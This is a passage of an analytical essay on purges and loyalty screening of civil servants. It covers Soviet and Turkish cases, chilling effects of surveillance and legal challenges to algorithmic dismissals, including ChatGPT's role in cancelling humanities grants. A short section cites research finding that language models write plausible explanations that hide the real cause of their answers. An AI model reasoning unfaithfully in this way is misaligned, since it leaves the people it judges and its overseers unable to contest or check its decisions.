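A ruler may not mind the false positives in these calculations. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran Stalin's secret police, told his officials it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". Stalin reportedly said that a purge of the party achieved its goal even if only 5% of those killed were truly enemies, and a list that is 15.5% correct would meet that standard.

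Gregory and colleagues built a formal model to show how such indifference can be rational. In the model, the dictator falls if the share of enemies in the population passes some limit. The secret police label each person an enemy or not, with a certain probability of being right. The dictator removes enough of the people labelled enemies to bring the share back under the limit.

Suppose 10% of the ministry's 100,000 officials are enemies, the ruler is safe once that share falls to 5%, and the police are right 90% of the time. Half the people the police label as enemies are innocent, so the ruler has to remove about 11,100 officials to reach 5%, compared with 5,300 with perfect information. The ruler does this knowing that about half of those removed are innocent, because the alternative is losing power.

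The result depends on each removal doing the ruler little harm. In the example with 2% disloyal, the ministry has to replace 6.4 officials for every disloyal one it removes, and the Energy Department would have had to replace about 200 for every spy. A ruler might accept either ratio for palace guards, since one traitor among them could be fatal and new guards are easy to train. Neither ratio makes much sense for tax inspectors, because one disloyal inspector does limited harm and each replacement needs years of experience.

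A change in Soviet policy fits this reasoning. In 1930, when the regime was deporting richer peasants, the Politburo warned officials against including middle peasants, because this would make it harder to collectivise agriculture. The secret police even checked tax records when people complained. In 1937 and 1938, relatives of those arrested sent prosecutors 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month, which the regime mostly ignored. Stalin was presumably no more moral in 1930, but he needed the middle peasants' cooperation and his hold on power was less secure. The comparison is only suggestive, since much else had changed by 1937.

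Another reason to tolerate mistakes is that even a fairly inaccurate list can frighten officials into obedience. The deterrent depends on how much resisting raises an official's risk of dismissal. With the 90% test, a loyal official has a 10% chance of dismissal and a disloyal one a 90% chance, so loyalty is much safer, even though most of the people dismissed are innocent. If the test were barely better than chance, and the risks were 45% for loyal officials and 55% for disloyal ones, loyalty would offer little protection. Officials might then work hard out of general terror, look for another job, or decide that they had little to lose by resisting.

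Removing innocent people can also create the enemies a ruler fears. Gregory and colleagues describe how the peasants Stalin deported in the early 1930s were "embittered beyond redemption" by 1937. Many were finding their way home, which helped convince him that he needed a second, much bloodier campaign. A modern government that dismisses 9,800 loyal officials leaves them alive, angry and familiar with how its ministries work. Some will also sue if the government answers to courts. Even Turkey corrected its ByLock list once an error became public.

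Better AI could therefore reduce the harm done by each purge while making purges more likely. In the model, a ruler with more accurate information removes fewer people in a purge, and fewer of them are innocent. But accurate information and easy removals also make repression more attractive relative to winning support, so a ruler who would have hesitated to purge without knowing who was disloyal might go ahead with an accurate list. The model does not show which effect would be larger for a civil service. A ruler who wrongly believes the list is accurate would have the same reason to go ahead, and would remove many more innocent people than expected.

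## How officials behave when they are watched

Officials who expect a search for disloyalty will change what they say and do, so the search alters the evidence it depends on. The standard account of this behaviour comes from the economist Timur Kuran. His *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, how they would vote in a secret ballot, from the public preference they declare to others. Preference falsification occurs when the two differ.

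Before people in Kuran's model take a side, they consider how others will reward or punish them for it. The rewards grow with the number of people already on that side. They also consider the integrity they lose by hiding their real view, and they lose more the further their stated view is from it. They ignore their chance of changing the outcome, because one voice in a country hardly matters. (It matters more in a small office, where a single objection might stop a bad decision.) Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of open opposition they must see before they will join it.

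Suppose six officials in a licensing office all think a new instruction is unlawful. Ana will object whatever the others do. Ben will object once one colleague has, Carla once two have, and so on up to the sixth official, who waits for the other five. If Ana speaks at the next meeting, Ben joins her, then Carla, and eventually all six object. If the minister dismisses Ana before the meeting, Ben waits for somebody else to start, and none of the remaining five objects, even though they all still think the instruction is unlawful.

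An office with two officials willing to object first would be harder to silence. If the minister dismissed one of them, the other could still object, and the remaining four would follow. But the dismissal might also frighten the officials who remained. If each now needed to see one more colleague object than before, nobody would go first, and the minister would again hear no objections.

The process can also run in reverse. If a colleague about to retire spoke up in Ana's place, all five might follow, which would surprise the minister and probably the five themselves. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest.

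### What fear hides from the ruler

Wintrobe argued in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. As a result, he knows less about who supports him and has more reason to feel insecure.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) formally models how repression makes public support less informative. A popular ruler always receives public support, while an unpopular one receives it with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the ruler's initial chance of being popular is *p*, a show of support raises it to *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*]. With *p* at 50%, support raises the chance to 91% when *q* is 10%, but only to 53% when *q* is 90%. A minister can apply the same formula to an official's professions of loyalty, which are almost no evidence of loyalty once nearly every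 disloyal official makes them too.

But Wintrobe's conclusion that repression makes rulers less secure doesn't always follow. In the model, a more repressive state can also send in its security forces more easily. A very repressive ruler therefore sends them in every time, without knowing whether anyone was about to rebel, and survives. Moderately repressive rulers are in the most danger, because people fear them enough to make applause an unreliable sign of support, but they don't have enough force to ignore it. For a similar reason, the dilemma matters less in a purge if the ruler can replace officials easily.

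### What a model learns from frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang has applied the dilemma to machine learning. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored their political sensitivity with a Chinese company's model. People who had lived with censorship for decades had left out much of what a censor would want to detect, so AI trained on their posts had little to learn from. More of the same data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved its accuracy significantly.

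Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially in political crises, when a government presumably needs accuracy most. Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that Twitter posts can't fully make up for the gap, partly because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western platforms.

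Yang studied censorship, but a personnel office screening for loyalty would face the same problem. Suppose it trains a classifier on the messages of officials it has dismissed and officials it has kept. Before the purge, some disloyal officials complain openly in their messages. Once dismissals begin, everyone stops complaining, and the classifier has to rely on whatever differences remain, such as how often officials praise the leader, so it learns to detect compliance. It could then rate a loyal official who warns that a programme is failing as less loyal than a disloyal one who praises it.

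Large language models avoid part of this problem, because most were trained on huge amounts of uncensored argument and can already recognize dissent. This advantage depends on the training text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that a model trained on the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike associated democracy and freedom with very different adjectives than one trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. But no training text can supply what frightened officials leave out of their messages, so a government's best evidence is its archive from before they were afraid, which gets older every year.

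### Is behaviour harder to fake than words?

A government could monitor what officials do instead of reading what they write. Metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where, would show that an official who regularly praises the minister also regularly phones the minister's rival. Law describes leaked material on surveillance technology that China exports, which uses AI to score network traffic and users' behaviour and to flag some users as suspicious. Turkey's investigators also relied on metadata when they traced ByLock users through connection records that the users could not edit.

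This is a good argument, because changing one's friends and habits is far harder than changing one's vocabulary. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) reply in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that people still change their behaviour once they know which signals the authorities use. They leave phones at home, take other routes and meet in person. ByLock users who connected through VPNs were already harder to trace. Officials may also drop a colleague who has fallen out of favour, so a network map drawn after a purge would partly show who had cut contact out of fear.

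Metadata is most useful for contacts from before the search began, and for people the government already suspects. It also doesn't show why people were in contact. Someone who phones a dismissed director every week may be plotting, or may be the only colleague who still asks how the director is.

### How a few dismissals change many people's conduct

Officials who want to be safe may do more than stay silent. They may practice anticipatory obedience, which means doing what they think a superior wants before any order is given. *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech* makes the related point that fear of punishment is "productive" as well as repressive, because it generates compliant speech and conduct.

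Suppose a ministry of 100,000 people dismisses 100 of them. The average risk of dismissal is one in a thousand, which would hardly change anyone's behaviour. But suppose the staff believe that all 100 had openly criticised the leader, and that only 400 people had ever done so. Criticism now seems to carry a one-in-four risk, and keeping quiet almost none. The other 99,600 have a reason to stay quiet, and the nervous ones have a reason to show support without being asked. If the ministry never explains the dismissals, they may also avoid anything else that could have been the cause, such as having lunch with a colleague who might be under suspicion.

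None of this requires an order from the leader, who can truthfully deny having given one. But officials are guessing what the leader wants, and some will go too far, perhaps cancelling a programme the leader would have kept.

### Whether belief in monitoring is enough

If officials change their behavior because they believe they are being watched, a government could get much of this effect without reading any messages. The reported warning to staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency could have made people careful whether or not AI was monitoring them.

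The cleanest evidence comes from a November 2023 survey experiment in Kazakhstan, in which 5,025 people were randomly given a reminder of government surveillance, an assurance of privacy, or neither. The reminder lowered the response rate to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. According to *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, nearly all of the effect came from people who followed foreign media. Among the others it was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reminder therefore mainly silenced the people most likely to know something the government would not want to hear.

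The reminder did not change how closely people were monitored, so their beliefs alone must have caused the three-point difference. That difference is small, but everyone in the study already lived under the same surveillance, and the people who got no reminder may have been holding back too. The assurance of privacy had no effect, which suggests that a government can frighten people much more easily than reassure them.

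Evidence from democracies points the same way. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The surveillance had been running for years, so the main change that month was that the public knew about it. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* cites a study of the United States and 40 of its trading partners, which found that people made fewer Google searches for terms that might interest the government after the revelations. The think tank also cites an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which awareness of surveillance made people less willing to express minority political views online. The Intercept (2016) reports that one in six writers surveyed by PEN America, a free-expression group, had curbed what they wrote.

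These studies are fairly strong evidence that believing they are being watched is enough to make some people say less. None of the studies tested people who could lose a government job, so they are much weaker evidence of how much officials would change. The effect on officials could well be larger, because they have more to lose than someone answering a survey.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think such beliefs are fragile. They call the strategy a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know when the guard is looking. They argue that the bluff fails when people see the system make mistakes or watch somebody abuse it. In 2022, for example, local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Staff in a ministry may get fewer chances to recognise a bluff. If a colleague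 disappears from the office without explanation, they can't tell whether software flagged the colleague correctly, flagged them by mistake or wasn't involved.

### What US federal employees reported

In August 2025, the US Office of Personnel Management cancelled that year's annual survey of federal government staff. The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit, ran a replacement. *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) reports that only 22.5% of respondents were confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation, compared with 71.9% in the official 2024 survey. The share who said their organisation did not tolerate political coercion and similar abuses fell from 56% to 25.2%.

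The two surveys are not directly comparable. About 11,000 employees answered the new one in November and December 2025, while the official survey gets around 500,000 replies, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* reports that the new survey's link was public and that unions helped distribute it, so angry employees may have been more likely to reply. This would explain the whole drop from 71.9% in the share confident about reporting violations only if employees without that confidence were about nine times as likely to answer as those with it. Very frightened employees may also have avoided a survey about their bosses, which would bias the result the other way.

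*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) is a sturdier study, but it measures morale rather than fear. It uses Gallup's panel of US workers from 2022 to early 2026 to compare changes among federal employees with changes among similar state and local government employees, whom the 2025 reforms did not affect. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the reforms. Federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.40 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025 and was still well below trend a year after the reforms began. Their trust in the workplace also fell. Democrats and independents reacted strongly, while Republicans hardly reacted at all. The study can't separate fear of dismissal from anger at the layoffs, and it doesn't cover monitoring.

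### Chinese officials who stopped deciding

The best evidence on what officials do when watched comes from China's anti-corruption campaign. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Wang (2022) matched the dates of 2,905 visits that provincial inspection teams made to lower governments between 2013 and 2017 with 545,753 plots of land that local officials proposed for auction. Proposing plots is a routine part of the job and an important source of local revenue. The month after an inspection, the area proposed fell by around 15%. When Wang compared inspected counties only with others that had the same recent history of inspections, the drop was 25–40%.

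Further tests by Wang suggested that a fall in corruption was not the main reason for the drop in land auctions, which China had introduced to prevent corrupt sales. The inspectors' presence does not seem to explain the drop either, since a typical visit lasted 39 days and the matched comparison still showed large effects in the third and fourth months.

Officials told Wang in interviews that their work had depended on shortcuts that broke some rule without enriching anyone, such as borrowing from one project's budget for a more urgent one. Inspectors, whose promotions depended on how many cases they found, punished those shortcuts too. Officials also cut back on work in general, because every project gave inspectors another chance to look into their past. A saying in the bureaucracy runs, "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

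Wang's study is strong evidence that oversight can paralyse honest officials. But the inspections it covered were real, visible and backed by punishment, so the study can't show that a rumour of monitoring would have the same effect.

### Leaving, leaking and stalling

Officials who won't conform can leave. Fenizia and Makridis found that the share of US federal employees looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points in early 2025, but the increase disappeared later in the year. They found no sign that Democrats left at a higher rate than Republicans, even though Democrats were much unhappier. If that holds, the pressure of 2025 left the government with a smaller workforce that had worse morale and much the same political makeup.

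Anticorruption investigations can also affect who applies to the civil service. For each additional senior official investigated in a Chinese province, the civil servants recruited there that year reported 22% fewer college activities, according to SCCEI's *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants*. The research it summarises attributes this to the loss of informal income, not fear of inspectors.

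Others stay and leak. An official who is afraid to object in a meeting may still talk to a journalist, as more than two dozen US federal employees did in 2025 for the investigation into monitoring at their agencies. Monitoring work accounts probably deters some of these people and leads the rest to use private phones. It may also turn an internal complaint that the minister could have handled quietly into a news story.

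Quiet resistance is the hardest response to detect. An official who wants to sabotage a policy can insist on every form, consultation and signature. The frightened officials Wang described did much the same out of caution, and some went back to add procedures they had previously skipped. The delays would look identical in the files a model reads, and a suspicious superior might fire a frightened official for sabotage. China's leaders came to treat inaction as an offence. Premier Li Keqiang called it "another form of corruption" in 2015, and the city of Luoyang set up secret units to inform on officials who did too little.

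## Challenging a dismissal based on secret or algorithmic evidence

A government may dismiss an official for stalling when the official was only being careful, or for using an app the official never installed. To prove the mistake, the official needs a reason specific enough to answer, the data behind it (such as a message or an informer's report), and an explanation of how the data led to the conclusion. An independent judge must then hear the case and order a remedy before the official's career is over. Governments withheld several of these things long before they used computers.

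### Unnamed informants under Truman

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all US civil servants and applicants. The FBI checked their names against its files and investigated further if it found anything suspicious. Boards of officials held hearings, and a central Loyalty Review Board heard appeals. The accused could bring a lawyer and witnesses, but the order let the FBI withhold its informants' names, even from the boards. The government checked more than four million people and dismissed or rejected a few hundred. Thousands more resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision, and nobody knows how many of them were hiding something.

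Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the US Employment Service, lost her job under this programme. The board told her it had information that she had belonged to the Communist Party and associated with Communists. She denied having been a member and produced witnesses and dozens of sworn statements, and nobody testified against her. The board members did not know who the informants were and had no sworn statements from them. When her lawyer pressed the point, the chairman, Seth Richardson, replied that the FBI had vouched for five or six of the informants.

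Bailey had been given a reason, but she could not answer it without knowing who had seen her, where and when. A source or a classifier that is right about most people can still be wrong about one, so Richardson's reply helped her no more than a claim of 90% accuracy would help an official whom a classifier had flagged.

In *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), an appeals court upheld Bailey's dismissal by two votes to one. The majority held that the constitutional guarantee of due process did not protect a government job. But the court struck down a three-year ban on re-employing her, because the ban was a punishment and required a trial. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1951, which left the ruling in place.

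William Greene, the general manager of a private company with Navy contracts, lost his security clearance in 1953, and with it his job, because of confidential statements that he never saw. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the president had authorised the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood this way. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that people must be able to see and rebut the evidence, especially when it comes from witnesses who might be forgetful, malicious or lying. But the Court did not decide whether the Constitution guaranteed that right, so an explicit order might have made the same procedure lawful. By the time of the ruling, Greene had been out of his post for six years and had worked as a draftsman for about a quarter of his old salary.

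### What the European court objected to in the ByLock cases

The main evidence in the Turkish cases was data from the server of ByLock, a messaging app. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya, the teacher from Kayseri. Turkish law required proof that he had knowingly and willingly joined an armed terrorist organisation. The judges found, by eleven votes to six, that the Turkish courts had not established this and had instead treated use of ByLock as proof of both membership and intent, which made a finding of guilt almost automatic.

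Turkey violated Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights when it treated the use of a messaging app as enough to convict someone. Article 7 bars punishment for anything that was not a crime when the person did it, and nobody reading the Turkish criminal code could have foreseen that using the app would lead to a conviction. Turkey had told the Council of Europe that it was suspending some Convention rights because of the coup attempt, but governments cannot suspend Article 7, even in an emergency.

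The European Court of Human Rights also found a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial. Yalçınkaya never got access to the raw data from ByLock's server. The Turkish courts gave no reasons for withholding it and did not address the defence's doubts about its integrity. The European Court held that if the defence can't test electronic evidence itself, the trial court must examine it all the more closely, but it did not rule that a defendant must always have access to the raw data.

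Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, said the European judges had exceeded their authority by re-examining evidence. The government argued in more detail in *Case of Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025), a later suit by 239 people at the European Court of Human Rights. It said that only members of the organisation used ByLock, so anyone who took the trouble to install it had submitted to the organisation's will. It also said that Turkish courts had weighed other evidence against each applicant, and that these applicants, unlike Yalçınkaya, had received the detailed reports on their ByLock accounts.

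The last of these points is the strongest, because a defendant who has the report can at least dispute it. But Turkish courts had convicted some of the 239 without waiting for the reports, on the ground that the content didn't matter. The argument about submission is weaker. Even if every user belonged to the Gülen movement, many had joined what they took to be a religious community, and some may not have known of any plan to use force. The European court found the same violations as before, but it awarded no damages and left the applicants to ask for new trials.

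In May 2026 the court extended its reasoning to the case of Şaban Yasak, whose conviction rested mainly on his alleged work with the movement's students. It found a violation of Article 7, again by eleven votes to six, and reversed a smaller panel's 2024 ruling, according to *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026), a statement by the ECBA, an association of defence lawyers that had intervened in the case.

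These victories have changed little so far. A Kayseri court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again in September 2024, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish court again convicts teacher of terrorism* (2024). The European court ruled for 2,659 applicants in similar cases during 2025. By October 2026 Turkish courts had agreed to reopen 1,499 of those cases, but only 24 had ended in a final acquittal. These Turkish government figures appear in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026). The rest were still before trial or appeal courts, which is evidence of delay but leaves the outcome of most retrials unknown. In December 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, again called on Turkey to fix the underlying problem.

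### Losing a job without a criminal charge

The Yalçınkaya ruling concerned a prison sentence. A dismissed official who is never charged can't rely on a criminal court to require proof of intent, and a government needs much less evidence to dismiss someone than to convict them.

A development agency in Ankara ended Hamit Pişkin's contract in July 2016 under one of the emergency decrees. The decree covered anyone whom an employer considered to have links to a terrorist organisation. When Pişkin sued, the Turkish courts checked that the agency had the power to dismiss him, but not whether he had any such links. In *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated his rights to a fair hearing and to respect for private life. It accepted that an employer could use a simplified procedure in an emergency, without hearing the employee first, but a court then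 had to examine the real reason for the dismissal and the evidence for it.

Officials named in the decrees had even fewer ways to challenge their dismissal. At first it was unclear whether any Turkish court could hear their cases. In January 2017 the government created a seven-member appeals commission, and that June the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Köksal, a dismissed teacher, had to apply to the commission before bringing a case to the court. The commission decided cases from written files, without hearings. The government chose most of its members, so it was not independent.

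The commission finished in January 2023, having accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or 14%. A few of these concerned closed institutions, but the figure is a rough minimum for how often the purge was wrong, because a body with close ties to the government had little reason to rule in applicants' favor. The last applicants had waited more than six years since their dismissal, and those who were rejected could go to an administrative court only after the commission's decision.

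### Secret scores in Houston

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The score estimated how much a teacher had raised pupils' test results above the level the software predicted. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, treated its code as a trade secret, and the district did not check the results. The district admitted that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the calculation for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

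The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed its due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. He rejected the argument that the scoring method was irrational, so the problem was mainly the secrecy. He also saw no need to force SAS to publish its code, because a public employer that can't explain a score without revealing a company's secrets can stop firing people over that score. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

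The Houston claim worked because the teachers' contracts gave them a legal interest in their jobs. An at-will employee may have no such interest. A US official in Schedule Policy/Career could be dismissed over a secret score, with no appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) and perhaps no due process claim.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

An open method can also be unfair if the government makes the accused disprove the result. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records. If the two didn't match, the program spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

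Suppose a student earned nothing in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits, then earned A$13,000 in the second half. The program would average this income to A$500 a fortnight across the year and calculate a debt as if the student had hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. To avoid the debt, the student would have to find payslips that might be years old.

The scheme wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people. Anyone who understood the arithmetic could see the mistake, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, rejected the method in several cases in 2017. The government did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish those decisions, other recipients could not cite them, and the scheme continued until the government conceded in late 2019 that such debts were unlawful. A government could protect a bad loyalty score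 in the same way, by quietly reinstating the few officials who found the flaw and continuing to use the score on everyone else.

### The European Union's right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to know how the system had actually used her data to reach that result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing her a complicated formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

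That would help an official a good deal, because someone who learns that a score would have been harmless without a particular union membership knows what to challenge. But the right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the same court had held that a score counts as such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily, so a human signature does not necessarily defeat the claim. A personnel office could still argue that its managers treated the score as only one consideration, and the official would need evidence of how they used it.

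### What discovery revealed about the humanities grants

US courts can order a party to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. A case about grants rather than jobs shows its value. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In its letters, the agency told recipients that it was redirecting money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" but did not mention AI.

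Scholars' associations and writers sued. The government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of its decision, but none showed who had chosen the grants or how. Judge Colleen McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more. The government still claimed that 96 documents were privileged. In February 2026, McMahon's *Opinion and Order* (2026) rejected every claim and noted that 36 of the documents did not involve a lawyer.

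The new documents and testimony showed that two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had run the process without reading the grant applications. The agency's staff had already rated the grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that agency staff had rated as having no such links. His instruction began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it.

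*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) quotes some of ChatGPT's classifications. ChatGPT classified an edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged a whaling museum and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the letters, had not known that ChatGPT was used and had asked DOGE to spare some of the grants, but DOGE refused.

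The government suggested that any bias against a viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because officials had chosen the tool, written the instruction and adopted its answers. Nobody could identify any grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. On May 7, 2026, she ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

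McMahon also thought it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had produced them. That is possible, but the wording of the instruction may be enough to explain the answers, since nearly any humanities project can be said to relate to diversity "at all". The instruction and descriptions survived in a spreadsheet, so an expert could test both explanations by giving ChatGPT the same descriptions with a stricter question.

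A dismissed official would find it hard to repeat this success. The plaintiffs included associations with tens of thousands of members, and they needed a judge willing to doubt the government's account of its own records. Even so, the final ruling took 13 months. An earlier order had stopped the government from spending the money elsewhere, but several grants were meant for work in a period that had ended by May 2026.

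### Why a language model's verdict is hard to test

A large language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same file can get a different verdict on a second run. Suppose a model flags a certain kind of borderline file in 30% of runs. If an agency runs it once on 1,000 such files, it will flag about 300 officials. A second run would also flag about 300, but only about 90 officials would be flagged both times. An official who reran the test once and got a clean result would prove little, since the agency could run it again and get the opposite. Running the file a hundred times would show how unstable the verdict was.

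Users can often set a model's randomness to zero, but its answers may still vary because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. Many such differences are only in wording and would not change a yes to a no. They matter most in borderline cases, where the person dismissed has the best reason to appeal.

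The explanation that comes with a verdict may not be the real reason for it. Fox told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain. A language model writes its answer in order, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the verdict, unless the model had first worked through the question in hidden text. Asking for the reasoning first helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

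An official could therefore refute the written reason without addressing the actual cause. If a model rated an email as hostile because of the writer's dialect, but its explanation cited a remark about a deadline, the official could spend the whole hearing on the deadline.

Dismissed officials will often have no evidence to refute, because nobody kept a record of it. A manager can paste a personnel file into a chatbot, read the answer and write a dismissal letter that doesn't mention the chatbot. Companies also retire old models, so an official who waits six years for a decision, as some in Turkey did, might find that the model no longer exists.

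### What a log would fix

An agency could remove much of the difficulty of challenging a dismissal by keeping a log. The log would need to contain the exact text the model received, the instruction, the model's version and settings, every output, and what the reviewer did next. It should include earlier versions of the instruction, because a manager could otherwise try ten and record only the one that flagged the person he wanted flagged. It should also cover the officials whom the model cleared. Without those entries, nobody could tell whether the agency had dismissed one official for a remark it ignored when a favoured colleague made it.

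The official should see the relevant entries before the dismissal takes effect, and an independent expert should be able to rerun the model, changing one detail at a time. If the result changes when the expert deletes a union membership, the official has found a ground for dismissal that the explanation may have omitted. The agency would have to keep a copy of the model or use one whose supplier promised to keep a copy. If a file contains real secrets, a judge or a lawyer with security clearance could examine it, but the official would then depend on someone else to spot errors.

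A log showing when a model was first run could help to expose a dismissal that came before the evidence for it. In Yalçınkaya's case, dated police reports revealed that sequence. But a log can't establish whether an informer's report in the file is true, and it won't make a bad criterion fair.

### The view that algorithms are easier to audit than people

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires people to keep the right records. An investigator can run a program a thousand times, changing one fact each time. A supervisor can't be tested this way, may lie, and may not know why one employee seemed less trustworthy than another.

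The argument holds only if outsiders can query the program. Bailey's lawyer would have learned far more from such a program than from Richardson's assurance about the informants. But Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores, even though the same formula was used for every teacher. People also decide which program to use, what to ask it and whether to believe the answer, so an audit of the program covers only part of the decision. In the grants case, the spreadsheet recorded the question, but it took testimony under oath to establish that nobody had read the applications or understood how ChatGPT would interpret DEI.

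An agency that is using a model to purge its staff has the least reason to keep a good log, so a legal duty to keep one would need a penalty for breaking it. Courts already have a suitable penalty. If an agency can't produce the record, the judge can assume that the record would have helped the person who was dismissed. Judge Illston used this penalty over the deleted Signal messages about staff cuts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

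## Hiring and promoting by political loyalty

The reformers behind the Pendleton Act of 1883 thought politicians would dismiss fewer officials if they could not choose the successors. A government that wants its offices to keep working can remove only as many people as it can replace. Courts in occupied Germany found this when they ran short of lawyers without Nazi ties.

A list of vetted candidates lets a government find replacements and check their politics before it dismisses anyone. It also makes officials who have lost their legal protection easier to dismiss, because being hard to replace may be their only remaining protection.

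### Party cards and the nomenklatura

By the 1980s about one Soviet adult in ten belonged to the Communist Party. Applicants needed recommendations from three established members and then served a year as candidates, so joining took effort and gave colleagues time to observe them. Many careers stalled without membership, which made it weaker evidence of belief.

The Soviet Communist Party filled important jobs through the *nomenklatura*, a system of lists that dates from the 1920s. Each party committee, from the Central Committee in Moscow down to the districts, kept a list of posts that nobody could fill without its approval. The lists covered factory directors and newspaper editors as well as party officials. The committees also kept files on the people in these posts and on a reserve of candidates. China's Communist Party still uses this kind of system, which is where its category of "centrally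 managed" officials comes from.

Stalin had many potential replacements when he purged the Soviet elite in 1937 and 1938. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite* (1979) traces many of the replacements to a drive that began in 1928, when the party started sending workers and young Communists to technical institutes. Alexei Kosygin graduated from a textile institute in 1935 and was the minister for the textile industry by 1939. In March 1939, Stalin told a party congress that more than 500,000 people had risen to leading posts in five years. The party had trained many of them to build factories, not to replace purge victims, but their availability made the purge easier for the regime to survive.

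### The Project 2025 database

An incoming US president has thousands of political posts to fill, and no party committee supplies the names. Project 2025, led by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, built an online personnel database before the 2024 election. Heritage hoped to have 20,000 people in it by the end of that year.

Applicants filled in a questionnaire about their political philosophy, in which they named a living policy figure they admired and agreed or disagreed with statements such as that the president should be able to pursue an agenda "without hindrance from unelected federal officials". The questions measured ideology only among people who answered honestly, since anyone could guess which answers Heritage preferred. The date on the form may have been better evidence than the answers, because people who signed up in 2023, when Trump might still have lost,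 took a small professional risk that those who signed up after the election did not.

Trump disowned Project 2025 during the campaign, but NBC News reported in November 2024 that his transition team was using the project's database to help fill lower-level jobs. It is unclear how many people got posts through it.

### Questions from the White House

The Associated Press reported in January 2025 that incoming officials were asking career foreign policy staff at the White House's National Security Council whom they had voted for, which politicians they had given money to, and whether they had posted anything embarrassing on social media. Staff can lie about their votes because the ballot is secret, but federal records list larger donations by name, and anyone can search public posts.

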